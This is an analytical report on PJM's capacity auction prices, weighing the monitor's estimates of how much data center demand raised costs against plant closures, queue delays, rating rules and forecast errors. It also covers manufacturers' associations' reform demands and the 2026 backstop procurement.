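Lahvis and colleagues report the monitor's finding that, without the limits, data centers would have raised the total by 278% in 2026/27 and 283% in 2027/28. That increase would have made up about 74% of the total in both years, up from 64% in 2025/26. The effect of data centers on scarcity has therefore not faded, even though the percentages in the table decline.

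Customers did not pay those uncapped prices, so 74% is not the right share of their bills. But 45% may be too low, because the cap and floor came after the price jump in the 2025/26 auction. Without data centers, there might have been no jump and no floor. The monitor's percentages imply that, with neither data centers nor price limits, the 2026/27 total would have been about $5.1 billion and the average price roughly $110. On that comparison, data centers account for $11 billion of the actual $16.1 billion, or 68%.

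The choice also determines how much of the price increase data centers explain. The price rose by about $300 between 2024/25 and 2026/27, to $329.17. Data centers explain 49% of that rise if the price would have been $182 without them, and 73% if it would have been $110. Either way, the price would still have risen to several times its 2024/25 level.

Customers received little extra capacity for the money. In 2026/27, data centers raised the auction's total cost by 82% but the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7%. This is partly because PJM accepts all offers below the price floor, so it would have bought nearly as much without data centers. Even without price limits, a 278% increase in cost would have bought only 5.1% more capacity. Almost all the extra money went to plants that would have sold their capacity anyway.

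### What holding supply fixed leaves out

The monitor assumes that sellers would have made the same offers without data centers. That is reasonable for one auction held less than two years before delivery, but less so for four auctions in a row. With lower prices, owners would have closed more old plants and developers would have finished fewer new ones. The price without data centers would then have been higher than in the simulation, so the true effect of data centers would be smaller than the monitor's estimate.

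The monitor's method also has a bias in the other direction, because it does not count any supply reduction that data centers caused by delaying new power plants or making them more expensive. Data centers are a large part of why gas turbine manufacturers have more orders than they can fill. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate that global orders reached 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when factories could make only 60 to 70. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

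Monitoring Analytics is also advocating for PJM to take data centers out of the regular auction and buy capacity for them separately. That position probably doesn't affect its numbers, because the calculation is straightforward, but it may affect which ones the monitor emphasizes. The New Jersey report calls data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortages, but it relies heavily on the monitor's reruns, so it doesn't independently confirm the monitor's findings.

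Other research is less specific to PJM. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data Centers* (2026), by the consultancy E3, argues that several causes interact and that rates can rise sharply where demand has fallen. It notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached similar results everywhere except in PJM, and it describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived. Studies of retail rates are poorly suited to this question because PJM's capacity price affects factories hundreds of miles from the nearest data center. Comparing counties with and without data centers would miss an increase that both paid.

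### Data centers that did not exist yet

Most of the cost attributed to data centers comes from ones that were not yet operating when PJM made its forecasts. Utility Dive reported that unbuilt data centers account for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers in 2027/28. Over the first three auctions, new load accounts for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion attributed to data centers.

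This split partly reflects the order in which the monitor removes load. Removing the new data centers first brings the simulated price close to the floor, so also removing the existing ones can hardly lower it further. The split therefore doesn't show that existing data centers cost other customers almost nothing.

The $6.2 billion is not necessarily wasted, because PJM has to buy capacity before the demand arrives, and a data center that opens on schedule in 2027 will need it. Customers have paid for unnecessary capacity only to the extent that the forecast proves too high.

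### Why the causes add up to more than the total

The monitor also tested several of PJM's rules by rerunning the 2025/26 auction, in which the price rose ninefold. Bowring (2024) presented these results to Pennsylvania legislators in *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring*. The table adds the later result for data centers.

| What the monitor changed | How much lower the total would have been | Actual total compared with rerun |
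|---|---|---|
| Removed all data center load | $9.3 billion | 174% higher |
| Rated power plants by the old method | $4.4 billion | 49% higher |
| Counted plants kept open under special contracts | $4.3 billion | 41% higher |
| Required wind, solar, hydro and storage to offer | $4.1 billion | 39% higher |
| Rated gas plants on their winter output | $2.7–8.0 billion | 23–118% higher |

Even with the lowest estimate for the last row, these amounts add up to about $25 billion, for an auction that cost $14.7 billion. The sum can exceed the auction's cost because the demand curve is steep. Suppose the price is $300, and either removing 2,000 MW of data centers or bringing back 2,000 MW of closed plants would lower it to $100. Doing both might lower it only a little more. Each cause is counted as causing nearly the whole drop, so the two effects add up to $400, more than the $300 price.

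The monitor confirmed this in Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024). The separate savings from requiring wind, solar, hydro and storage to offer capacity and from counting the plants under special contracts add up to $8.4 billion, but making both changes at once would have saved $5.1 billion. Also using winter ratings for gas plants would have raised the saving to $7.6 billion, about half the auction's total cost.

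The monitor attributes 64% of the 2025/26 total to data centers, but the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Fixing PJM's rules, for example, could have prevented much of the same cost.

#### The rules behind the 2025/26 price

The new method for rating plants lowered the existing fleet's accredited capacity by more than it lowered the requirement. The monitor points out that the market looks much tighter under this method even when the plants are the same. The surplus over the requirement fell from about 8,100 MW for 2024/25 to about 900 MW for 2025/26, but part of that drop comes from measuring capacity in different units.

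The special contracts keep plants open that their owners want to close but the grid needs until new transmission lines are ready. PJM assumed that two such plants near Baltimore would be running when it calculated how much capacity the area needed, but it left them out of the supply in the auction. Customers therefore paid to keep the plants open and also paid a capacity price that was set without counting the plants' supply.

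Owners of wind, solar, hydro and storage did not have to offer their capacity, and some held it back. The monitor considers this an exercise of market power, because a company that also owns other plants gains from the higher price. PJM also limited gas plants' ratings to what they can produce in summer, even though they can produce more in cold weather and PJM's model places most of the risk of shortages in winter.

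In 2024 the monitor wrote that the extreme 2025/26 prices "were not primarily a result of the fundamentals" of supply and demand. By March 2026 it called data centers the primary reason for high prices, including in that auction. It made the earlier statement before it reran the auction without data centers. Both descriptions fit the reruns, since either different rules or a lower demand forecast would have prevented much of the increase.

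PJM disputed the criticism at the time. Its *Response to IMM 25/26 BRA Report* (2024) argues that with a different way of measuring risk and rating plants, the price would have reached its maximum across the region. It also faults the monitor for ignoring some of its own recent recommendations.

PJM ended the exemption for wind, solar, hydro and storage in 2025. The rated output that owners held back or had permission not to offer then fell from 9,819 MW for 2025/26 to 1,984 MW for 2026/27, based on figures in PJM's July 2026 auction report. PJM has also begun entering plants under special contracts into the auction at a price of zero. Prices in later auctions still reached the cap. The old rules may have been decisive in the 2025/26 auction, but they can't explain why prices have stayed high.

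### Closed plants and slow replacements

Generating capacity in PJM's region shrank before the price rose. Measured by rated output, it fell from 198,727 MW for the 2021/22 auction to 186,134 MW for 2025/26, with about 5,000 MW of that decline in the last year. Plant closures probably account for most of it, though changes in plants' ratings may have contributed.

The forecast peak rose by only about 3,300 MW between 2024/25 and 2025/26. In the year of the largest price increase, the loss of generation was therefore bigger than the growth in demand from all customers. The monitor's rerun removes every data center, including those already there in 2024/25, so it measures how much data centers add to the cost rather than what changed from one auction to the next.

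Since then, demand has been the larger factor. The forecast peak rose by 5,446 MW between the 2025/26 and 2026/27 auctions, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025), and data centers made up about three-quarters of the increase. Between the 2025/26 and 2028/29 auctions, the forecast rose by about 12,100 MW, while the data center load included in it grew by about 13,500 MW, so the forecast would have fallen slightly without data centers. Rated generation recovered by about 7,200 MW over the same auctions, which would have been ample for all other customers.

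Closures have continued. In the July 2026 auction, owners offered 3,541 MW less coal capacity than in the previous one, mainly because they plan to shut plants down. Some closures resulted from the low prices that had benefited factories. In mid-2024 the monitor estimated that 33,744 MW of coal, gas and other fuel-burning plants might close because their revenue was not expected to cover their costs. The $28.92 price was therefore unlikely to last, even without data center growth.

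New plants have been slow to replace the old ones. A 2026 study cited by Lahvis and colleagues found that new gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect to PJM's grid and getting an agreement. A backlog built up because PJM studied applications one at a time, including many speculative ones. It now studies them in groups and requires larger deposits. In the first round under the new process, developers applied to connect 811 projects with about 220,000 MW of output.

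Generation projects can be delayed even after they have an agreement to connect to the grid. Of the projects that asked PJM for more time between 2023 and 2025, 29% cited permits and 23% cited supply chains. A data center can open within two or three years, but planning and permitting a gas plant can take more than three years before construction starts. No one appears to have rerun an auction with a faster connection queue, so there is no dollar estimate of the queue's effect to compare with the monitor's other estimates.

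Transmission limits had less effect on factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania, because the zones where those limits raised the 2025/26 price were outside those states. Delays to new transmission lines reduced how much power several eastern zones could import in the July 2026 auction, but did not change the price, which was already at the cap everywhere.

PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortage to the surge in data center load and "the realities of global supply chain friction". This fits the numbers since 2025/26, but it is also convenient for PJM because it leaves out the years that projects spent in PJM's own queue. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* attributes the shortage to load growth, few new plants and retirements together.

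### Is the shortage only "on paper"?

In *PJM Auction Manufactures Scarcity on Paper and Sends Customers the Bill* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association doubts that the region is short of power. It argues that PJM treats uncertain data center demand as guaranteed and counts power plants at less than their full output, although the region has 202,288 MW of installed capacity. It also argues that PJM keeps new plants waiting in its connection queue, then charges customers for the resulting gap.

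The argument about installed capacity is the weakest. PJM discounts both the requirement and the supply, so the discount alone does not create a gap. Measured in rated output, the target for 2028/29 is about 199,000 MW, and PJM secured 8,716 MW less than that. The 202,288 MW of installed capacity looks sufficient because it includes 2,334 MW that owners sell outside the region or have withdrawn from its market, and 6,203 MW that they did not offer, mostly with permission. Owners failed to offer only 279 MW that they should have offered, which is too little to explain the shortage.

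The way PJM rates plants can still raise the price, as the monitor's rerun of the 2025/26 auction shows. The association would have a stronger case if it argued that particular ratings are too low, such as those for gas plants in winter.

Its complaint about the queue has merit, but the megawatts waiting there are a poor measure of how much capacity PJM is keeping out. In mid-2024 the queue held about 158,000 MW of combined-cycle gas, renewable and battery capacity. The monitor expected only about 5,400 MW of accredited capacity to come from it, based on past completion rates and PJM's ratings. That is less than the shortage in either of the last two auctions.

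The association also writes that more than 6,000 MW of new gas, solar and battery capacity cleared in July 2026, but little of this came from new power plants. Accredited capacity of these types rose by about that much, mostly because of the better ratings and fuel switches already mentioned, and because some plants had skipped an earlier auction.

### What the July 2026 heat wave shows

A week before the auction results, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Performed, PJM's Crisis Narrative Did Not* (2026) reported that during the hottest hours of 2 July, PJM had an average of about 9,700 MW of reserves that could respond within 30 minutes, compared with the roughly 3,200 MW it needed. Even in the tightest hour, reserves were 55% above the required level, and PJM exported power for much of the heat wave.

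PJM's request for cuts in demand shows that supply was somewhat tight. The association says demand approached levels the region had seen before, whereas Reuters reported a record. It acknowledges that manufacturers and other customers helped by using less power, some of them for payment. PJM's *Market Operations Report* (2026) counts 41 five-minute intervals of shortage pricing in July, or almost three and a half hours. PJM uses shortage pricing when some type of reserve falls below the level it wants. These intervals don't contradict the association's figures for 2 July, because they may have occurred on other days or involved faster reserves than the ones it counted.

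The larger problem is that one hot day is weak evidence of whether a grid meets a standard of one shortage in ten years. A grid that exactly meets the standard has about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without a shortage, and a grid with twice the risk still has about an 82% chance. A grid with too little capacity would therefore usually get through a whole summer without a shortage. Most of the risk in PJM's model is also in winter, so a summer day is not the hardest test.

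The heat wave fell in the 2026/27 delivery year, for which PJM had secured almost exactly the capacity it wanted. The shortages that the association disputes are in the auctions for 2027/28 and 2028/29. Spare reserves in July 2026 were to be expected from PJM's own figures, and they can't show whether there will be enough capacity in 2028.

### How wrong would the forecast have to be?

The association's criticism of the forecasts is harder to dismiss. Lahvis and colleagues summarize, by zone, PJM's data on how much of the large new load that utilities predicted for summer 2025 appeared.

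| Zone | Large new load in summer 2025, compared with forecast |
|---|---|
| Chicago area | 14% above |
| Dominion (Virginia and North Carolina) | 12% above |
| AEP (parts of Ohio and several other states) | 2% below |
| Public Service (New Jersey) | 12% below |
| FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities | Did not appear |
| Allegheny Power (includes western Pennsylvania) | Did not appear |
| PPL (Pennsylvania) | Did not appear |

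The forecast for AEP, whose zone includes Columbus, Ohio, was almost exactly right, but none of the new load predicted for FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities appeared. Load exceeded the forecast in some zones, including Dominion, which has the largest cluster of data centers in the country. These results cover only one summer and short-range forecasts. Errors could be much larger for 2028, when projects that are still only plans are supposed to be running.

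According to Charles River Associates, PJM lowered its demand forecast for 2027/28 after that year's auction. The lower forecast reduced the expected shortage but did not change the auction price.

However, a moderate forecast error would not have changed the latest price, because the region is so far short of the requirement. On the demand curve for 2028/29, the price falls below the $325 cap only when supply is about 1% above the requirement. With the capacity PJM secured in July 2026, that would have required a forecast peak about 9,000 MW lower, a reduction equal to more than half of all the new data center load in the forecast. If the forecast had been about 12,000 MW lower, the price could have fallen close to the floor.

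The forecasts are therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the capped price, unless most of the planned data centers never open or open years late. That could happen, since projects have run into local opposition and Utility Dive reports that developers have canceled some major ones. But there is no sign of an error that large in the zones where most new load was due in 2025.

Forecast errors can cost factories money even when the price is at the cap, because a predicted data center that never opens still raises its zone's share of the region's capacity cost. In 2025, predicted load failed to appear in places including northern Ohio and much of Pennsylvania, where many of those factories are.

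PJM has since hired Charles River Associates to prepare an independent forecast of data center demand through 2047. *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (Stover and Patria, 2026) describes an approach that adds up individual projects, compares the total with an analysis of the whole market and its constraints, and gives a range of uncertainty for the result. The comparison could show when projects that look plausible individually add up to more than the industry can build.

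## What do manufacturers' associations want, and who disagrees?

Manufacturers' associations want data centers to pay up front for the power lines and plants they need, and want independent checks on the forecasts behind PJM's capacity purchases. Data center companies reply that they pay their full cost and help cover the grid's fixed costs. That can be true of power lines even when data centers raise the capacity price for everyone. Power plant owners defend high prices as the way to get new plants built. Manufacturers also disagree among themselves, especially about long-term contracts for new plants.

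### The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's case against PJM

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2025), which has about 1,300 member companies, supported a competitive multistate market in a July 2025 letter to PJM's board and wrote that its members would pay a fair price for new plants. It objected to PJM's "doomsday messaging" and argued that the region had enough generation for the near term. It wanted PJM to clear its connection queue, put its auctions back on schedule and test its outlook against customers' assumptions. It complained that PJM had accepted unsupported additions to the utility AEP's demand forecast.

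David Mills, who chairs the board, replied a month later that high prices were "sending a clear investment signal". Mills (2025) did not address the request for alternative assumptions or the complaint about AEP. He also wrote that PJM had fallen short of its reliability requirement for the first time, though PJM's auction figures show it 139 MW above the requirement for 2026/27.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association criticized PJM more harshly when the price reached the cap again that December. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, called for new leadership at PJM in *'PJM Is Broken,' OMA Warns on Power Costs* (2025). In a memo that the association summarized in *New OMA Analysis Spotlights PJM Price Drivers, Reinforces Call for Reform* (2026), its consultant RunnerStone blamed high prices on late auctions, a multi-year pause on new applications to connect power plants, higher reserve targets and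 lower plant ratings.

In July 2026 the Ohio Manufacturers' Association asked FERC to investigate whether PJM's rules still produced "just and reasonable" rates, as federal law requires. It wanted clear rules on which large loads count in forecasts, proof that those projects are ready to build, and faster connections for power plants and storage. It also asked Congress to examine whether federal regulators were protecting customers.

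On 11 November the association went further, urging FERC in a letter to end PJM's role as the sole buyer of capacity. The letter cites a $60 billion windfall for owners of existing plants, according to *Energy*, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's news page for members. That is almost as much as the $63.6 billion total of the last four auctions, but plants need some of that money to stay open. The market monitor's highest estimate of what they need is $149 per megawatt-day. At that price, the capacity PJM bought would have cost about $30 billion, so a windfall of a little over half the total is easier to defend than $60 billion.

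Ohio's leading energy lawmakers are less hostile to PJM. Gongwer's *Lawmakers say state positioned to weather expected PJM shortage* (2026) reports that after the July auction, Senate Energy Committee chair Brian Chavez praised PJM's efforts to respond to states and improve its forecasts. House Speaker Matt Huffman had earlier raised the idea of leaving PJM, but policymakers have repeatedly acknowledged that this would be costly.

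### Independent checks on demand forecasts

The association's main demand at the statehouse is Senate Bill 457, the Electricity Forecast Integrity Act. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) described the plan in February, before the sponsors introduced it. An independent analyst would prepare a second demand forecast for each Ohio utility. Customers and other parties could challenge both forecasts and the data behind them, and the state utility commission would hold a public hearing.

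Republican Mark Romanchuk and Democrat Paula Hicks-Hudson sponsor the bill. Its supporters include the state's consumer advocate and the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank (Ohio Senate, *Senators Romanchuk and Hicks-Hudson Hosted News Conference on Electricity Forecast Integrity Act*, 2026). The sponsors introduced it on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Public Utilities Committee two days later (Ohio House of Representatives, *Senate Bill 457*, 2026). The association was still urging lawmakers to act on 20 November. If the bill does not pass before the two-year session ends in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

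The association cites AEP's Ohio territory as evidence that the bill is needed. Requests for data center capacity there fell from about 30 gigawatts to just over 5 after regulators imposed fees for studying the requests, which suggests that many were speculative. PJM reviews what utilities report and does not count every request, so the drop does not show that its forecast was six times too high.

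The bill would also apply only to Ohio's utilities, while PJM sets the capacity price from a forecast for the whole region. That forecast would have had to be about 9,000 MW lower to bring the July 2026 price below the cap. A more accurate Ohio forecast would probably do more to correct the state's share of the cost than to lower the price. That share still matters to a factory in northern Ohio, where the large new load predicted for summer 2025 never appeared.

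National industrial groups have taken the forecasting complaint to FERC. In May 2025, two groups that represent large industrial users, Industrial Energy Consumers of America and the Electricity Consumers Resource Council, signed a joint letter from the Electricity Customer Alliance (2025). The national association of state consumer advocates also signed it. Factories and households can agree most easily on forecasting, because both pay when predicted demand does not appear.

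### Do data centers pay their own way?

In its November letter, the Ohio association also asked that data centers contract and pay for infrastructure and power generation up front, according to The Highland County Press' *Ohio manufacturers urge federal regulators to 'retool' energy markets*. The association's consultant John Seryak had told state lawmakers that manufacturers already pay up front for some local line upgrades, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Centers Should Pay Upfront, OMA Says*.

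The association is opposed by the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to Canary Media. Aaron Tinjum of the coalition told the Ohio Capital Journal that members are committed to paying the full cost of infrastructure built to serve them. He said that by sharing the grid's existing fixed costs, they also ease pressure on other customers' rates.

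The argument about fixed costs holds only if new customers cost less per megawatt to serve than the network's current average. Suppose a local network costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 MW of peak demand, so customers pay $100,000 per megawatt. Data centers then add 1,000 MW. If serving them adds $50 million a year to the network's costs, the charge for existing customers falls to about $95,500 per megawatt. If it adds $150 million, the charge rises to about $104,500.

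The same data centers would, however, raise the capacity price by adding about 0.6% to PJM's forecast peak. With supply close to the requirement and no price cap, the increase would be about $67 per megawatt-day on the 2028/29 demand curve. A factory with a peak load share of 1 MW would pay about $23,000 a year more for capacity, five times what it saves on the network in the favorable case. Customers elsewhere in PJM would also pay the increase, without any saving on their local network.

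With the price at the current cap, another data center cannot raise it further and instead adds to the shortage. Over a longer period, higher prices might also bring in more supply. But even a data center that pays for its own lines and capacity does not compensate other customers for their higher prices.

A data center can avoid that effect by adding enough new supply. For 1,000 MW of peak demand, PJM needs about 940 MW of accredited capacity. If the data center pays for a new plant with that much accredited capacity, and the plant would not have been built otherwise, supply and the requirement rise by the same amount. A contract with an existing plant does not help, because it takes capacity that was already serving other customers. The association's demand would therefore protect factories from higher capacity charges only if data centers had to pay for new plants and those plants opened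 in time.

Whether data centers cover the cost of their own transmission lines depends on the terms of each deal. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AES Ohio Plan Is Risk-Shifting, Not Protection* (2026), the utility AES Ohio proposed to recover $2.77 billion over 40 years for transmission to serve two data center projects. The data centers would guarantee only about $1.4 billion, over 12 years. They might not pay the remaining $1.37 billion, but they would cover the full amount in about 24 years if they stayed and kept paying at the same annual rate. The association later reached an agreement with AES Ohio that relies more on upfront payment.

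PJM accepts part of the complaint. E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* reports that PJM called the path of rising demand and capacity costs "not sustainable" and argued that shielding other customers from the cost of data centers would take state and federal action as well as its own. Maryland legislator Lorig Charkoudian wants PJM itself to do more. Charkoudian (2026) told PJM on behalf of a caucus of state legislators that keeping data centers in the regular auction spreads their cost across all customers, and that high prices are a slow and expensive way to attract new power plants.

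### Should old plants earn as much as new ones?

On 15 July 2026, the day after PJM announced its latest auction result, lawyer Michael Kurtz proposed splitting the capacity market. He represents the Ohio Energy Group, an association of large industrial power users. He objected to an option in a May PJM report under which PJM would buy most capacity through long-term contracts and pay old and new plants the same price. PJM estimated that under current conditions a new combined-cycle gas plant might need between $633 and $2,070 per megawatt-day.

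*Bifurcated Capacity Market Under PJM Path A Option 2* (Kurtz, 2026) proposes keeping existing plants in a one-year auction with a price cap and floor. PJM would hold a separate auction for new plants, offering long-term contracts with no price cap, and would decide how much new capacity to buy. PJM would remain the buyer in both auctions. Customers would pay one blended price, but the proposal excludes large new users covered by PJM's backstop procurement.

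Kurtz illustrates the split with the 2027/28 auction. The 134,478 MW that PJM bought would make up 95.4% of the total, and the 6,516 MW shortfall would make up the other 4.6%. The table applies his figures to a factory with a peak load share of 1 MW, assuming that PJM fills the shortfall.

| How PJM pays for capacity | Average price per megawatt-day | Factory's annual charge |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants $333, new plants $633 | $347 | $117,400 |
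| Existing plants $333, new plants $2,070 | $414 | $139,800 |
| All plants $633 | $633 | $213,900 |
| All plants $2,070 | $2,070 | $699,600 |

The split would save this factory at least $96,500 a year compared with paying every power plant the price of a new one. Under the capped auction, which leaves the shortage unfilled, the factory would pay about $107,500. The split would raise that charge by 9% to 30% in return for a more reliable grid.

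The advantage also shrinks as new plants replace old ones. If new plants supplied 30% of capacity and the price for existing plants stayed the same, the blended price would be $423 at the low estimate and $854 at the high one.

American Municipal Power, which buys power for municipal utilities, has made a similar argument. In comments PJM (2026) published in February, the organization suggested that limiting individual generators to cost-based payments could be one way to hold prices down. Otherwise, it argued, customers would pay a large premium and get nothing for it.

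Generators object to paying existing plants less than the market price. After the 2026/27 auction, the Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive power producers, blamed years of low prices for closing plants too early and called higher prices "a signal to build" in *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*. It also warned that political intervention discourages investors. Yet it counted nearly 46 gigawatts of approved but stalled capacity and named permits and supply chains among the obstacles, which a higher price alone would not remove.

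In an August 2026 letter, East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC, 2026) objected more specifically that the price cap leads existing plants to sell their capacity in other regions. Kurtz sees little evidence of this. He notes that the neighboring Midwest market paid an average of $116 to $126 per megawatt-day for 2026/27, more than $200 below PJM's price, and that exporters must also pay for transmission. PJM's July auction data support him on the scale, since the capacity that owners sell outside the region or have withdrawn from PJM's market totals 2,334 MW, about 1% of installed capacity.

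EKPC also suspects that developers held back from the July auction hoping for 15-year contracts in the backstop procurement. Kurtz's plan could create the same incentive, since a developer has little reason to accept a one-year price if a better offer is coming. His plan would also need a workable definition of a new plant. Upgrades to existing plants supplied 208 of the 525 MW of new capacity in July, and owners might not invest in such upgrades if PJM paid only the capped price for the extra output.

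The Ohio Manufacturers' Association is also wary of long contracts, and warned in November that 15-year agreements could cost customers billions of dollars for demand that never appears. At $633 per megawatt-day, a 15-year contract for 1,000 MW would cost about $3.5 billion, even if no data centers opened.

The two groups also disagree about who should buy capacity. The association wants to end PJM's role as sole buyer, while Kurtz argues against leaving most purchases to suppliers. He expects that suppliers would have to negotiate privately with a few powerful plant owners, with no regulator approving the price. Ohio's utilities would find it especially hard to plan ahead, because customers can switch suppliers from month to month and the utilities are not allowed to own power plants.

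### Should factories follow the same rules as data centers?

Industrial groups want strict terms for data centers but fear that regulators will apply the same terms to factories. The Industrial Energy Consumers of Pennsylvania (2026) represents makers of aluminum, industrial gases and consumer products. In comments to the state's utility commission in July, it asked that new data centers pay for every grid upgrade they cause and that the commission not impose "data center–style requirements" on manufacturers.

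The concern arises because Pennsylvania's model tariff for large loads applies to customers of 50 MW or more, and a steel mill with an electric arc furnace can use that much. A brick plant with a peak load share of 1.6 MW is far below the limit. The Pennsylvania group proposes faster reviews and lower application fees for existing industrial customers that expand. It also proposes rules based on measurable features such as load factor, how fast demand changes and operating history. Operating history would favor an established mill, but the other tests might not, because an arc furnace melts steel in batches and draws power less steadily than many data centers.

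Paying in full up front could also be harder for manufacturers than for technology companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warned that manufacturers with large loads may be unable to afford high connection costs, ENR reports.

The Ohio association's energy group is challenging AEP Ohio's data center tariff in the state supreme court, arguing that a utility should not single out an industry without showing that it costs more to serve. Lindsey Short, who leads the association's energy work, warned that "manufacturers could be next". Ratepayer advocates had called the tariff a victory because it placed the cost and risk of grid investments on data centers (Zuckerman, 2025, *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs*). Some state lawmakers want a separate rate class for data centers, which a letter posted by the Ohio House of Representatives describes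 as protection against future capacity costs.

The association instead proposes charging any customer for the upgrades that customer causes. This avoids singling out an industry, but it would also apply to a new steel mill.

### Where manufacturers' interests diverge

Political promises of relief often cover only households. In early 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's states agreed to protect residential customers from capacity price increases and to allocate costs to data centers, according to a summary by Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Connect & Manage Alternative* (2026) also promises "Immediate Residential Customer Protection" in its title.

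Bill relief for households shifts costs to factories and shops unless data centers pay for it. Suppose households account for 40% of capacity costs and get a 10% discount. If all other customers cover the discount, their capacity charges rise by about 7%.

Manufacturers that sell to data centers have more mixed interests, because data center construction raises their power bills but also brings them orders. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, cites Virginia manufacturers that make components for data center infrastructure, including transformers. It warned FERC that separate federal rules for connecting data centers could lead to higher costs or discriminatory treatment for such companies.

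Some factories also have less to gain from lower capacity prices because they sell demand response. About 7.8 gigawatts of demand response won commitments for 2027/28, according to FERC's *Docket No. ER26-455-000*, worth around $900 million at the auction price. A steel mill with a peak load share of 100 MW that promises to cut 80 MW would pay about $10.8 million for capacity that year and earn about $9 million, before any fee to the company that manages its commitment. If the capacity price fell by half, the mill would save a net $0.9 million or so, while a similar mill that sold no demand response would save about $5.4 million.

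Data center operators may also pay for this flexibility. In October 2026, Google agreed to fund a program run by the energy company Voltus that will pay homes, businesses and factories to cut their power use or run their own generators when the grid is strained. The agreement added 1,070 MW to an earlier commitment of 100 MW, and Voltus expects to need three to four years to develop the full amount. Short called such efforts "worth exploring".

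## Which new rules would lower factories' costs, and which would add to them?

Taking planned data centers out of PJM's capacity auction would lower factories' costs the most, by about $52,500 a year per megawatt of peak load share in 2029/30. As of 5 December 2026, no rule did this. FERC had rejected one plan and had not ruled on another. The new rules for large power users mostly affect plants that use 50 MW or more, such as steel mills with electric arc furnaces.

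| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Effect on a factory's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop procurement | PJM wants to take offers in March 2027 | Little effect on the capacity price, and a possible extra charge |
| "Connect and manage" | FERC rejected most of it in October | Would have lowered the capacity price |
| Separate supply for data centers | Proposed | Would lower the capacity price |
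| Delay of the December auction | FERC had not ruled | Could lower charges from June 2029 |
| PJM's long-term reforms | Under discussion | Depends on the option |
| White House pledge | Released in March | None until regulators write it into rates |
| Limit on netting onsite generation | FERC approved a 50 MW limit in June | Higher for some large plants with generators |
| FERC's large-load order | PJM replied in November | Could limit transmission costs, but new steel mills may face the same terms as data centers |
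| State rules for large users | Vary by utility | Could limit the cost of local wires, with the same risk for mills |

### The backstop procurement

The backstop is a one-time purchase of new supply to fill the 6,831 MW shortage from the July 2026 auction. PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly what PJM estimates the July price would have been without the cap.

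PJM first planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October and rank them by delivery speed and cost, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* (2026). The day before offers were due to open, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* lists the three unresolved points: who pays, what companies owe if they leave PJM, and how much collateral suppliers must post. FERC encouraged PJM to file a new version instead of arguing these points in a long proceeding.

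PJM did so on 29 October. PJM would take offers from 1 to 28 March 2027 and post the results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

The purchase may be much smaller than planned. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies say it could be as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large new loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM will also subtract any new supply that data centers contract for themselves from the amount it buys.

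At the maximum average price, buying 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. The smaller purchase would cost about $130 million a year. These estimates exclude anything the new plants might earn in PJM's regular auctions, which could offset part of the cost.

PJM would divide the cost among zones according to the large new load each expects to add between summer 2026 and 2028/29, then bill the suppliers in each zone. Suppose a zone with 12,000 MW of peak demand accounts for a tenth of the region's growth. Its share of the larger purchase would be about $138 million a year. A factory there with a peak load share of 1 MW would pay none of this if data centers paid for all of it. If suppliers instead spread it evenly over all customers, the factory would pay about $11,500 a year, roughly a tenth of its current capacity charge.

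State regulators will therefore strongly influence what factories pay. PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the original plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). That is presumably Maryland's share, since it is far too small for the whole region. The amended plan no longer lets some municipal utilities and cooperatives stay out, so the factories they serve could pay too.

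The backstop would do little to lower the capacity price, because it is meant to add only enough supply to meet the reliability requirement, and the price would stay at the cap until supply rose far enough above that level. The grid would be more reliable, but factories would pay about the same capacity price, plus any share of the contract costs they had to cover.

PJM may also have trouble finding enough plants at $555, because its low estimate of what a new combined-cycle gas plant needs is $633. The limit applies to the average, so PJM could still accept some plants above $555 if it also found cheaper projects.

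The reduced forecasts support manufacturers' complaint that utilities had overstated demand. If the lower forecasts account for the whole drop from 6,831 to 630 MW, the forecast peak has fallen by about 6,600 MW. That would nearly eliminate the shortage, but it is less than the 9,000 MW needed to bring the July price below the cap. The new forecasts could also be too low, because a utility that reports more growth now raises its zone's share of the backstop's cost.

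### "Connect and manage"

PJM also proposed an approach it calls "connect and manage", which would let new data centers connect without new power supply if they agreed to have their power cut first when the grid is short. In October, FERC kept two small pieces of the plan and rejected the rest (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

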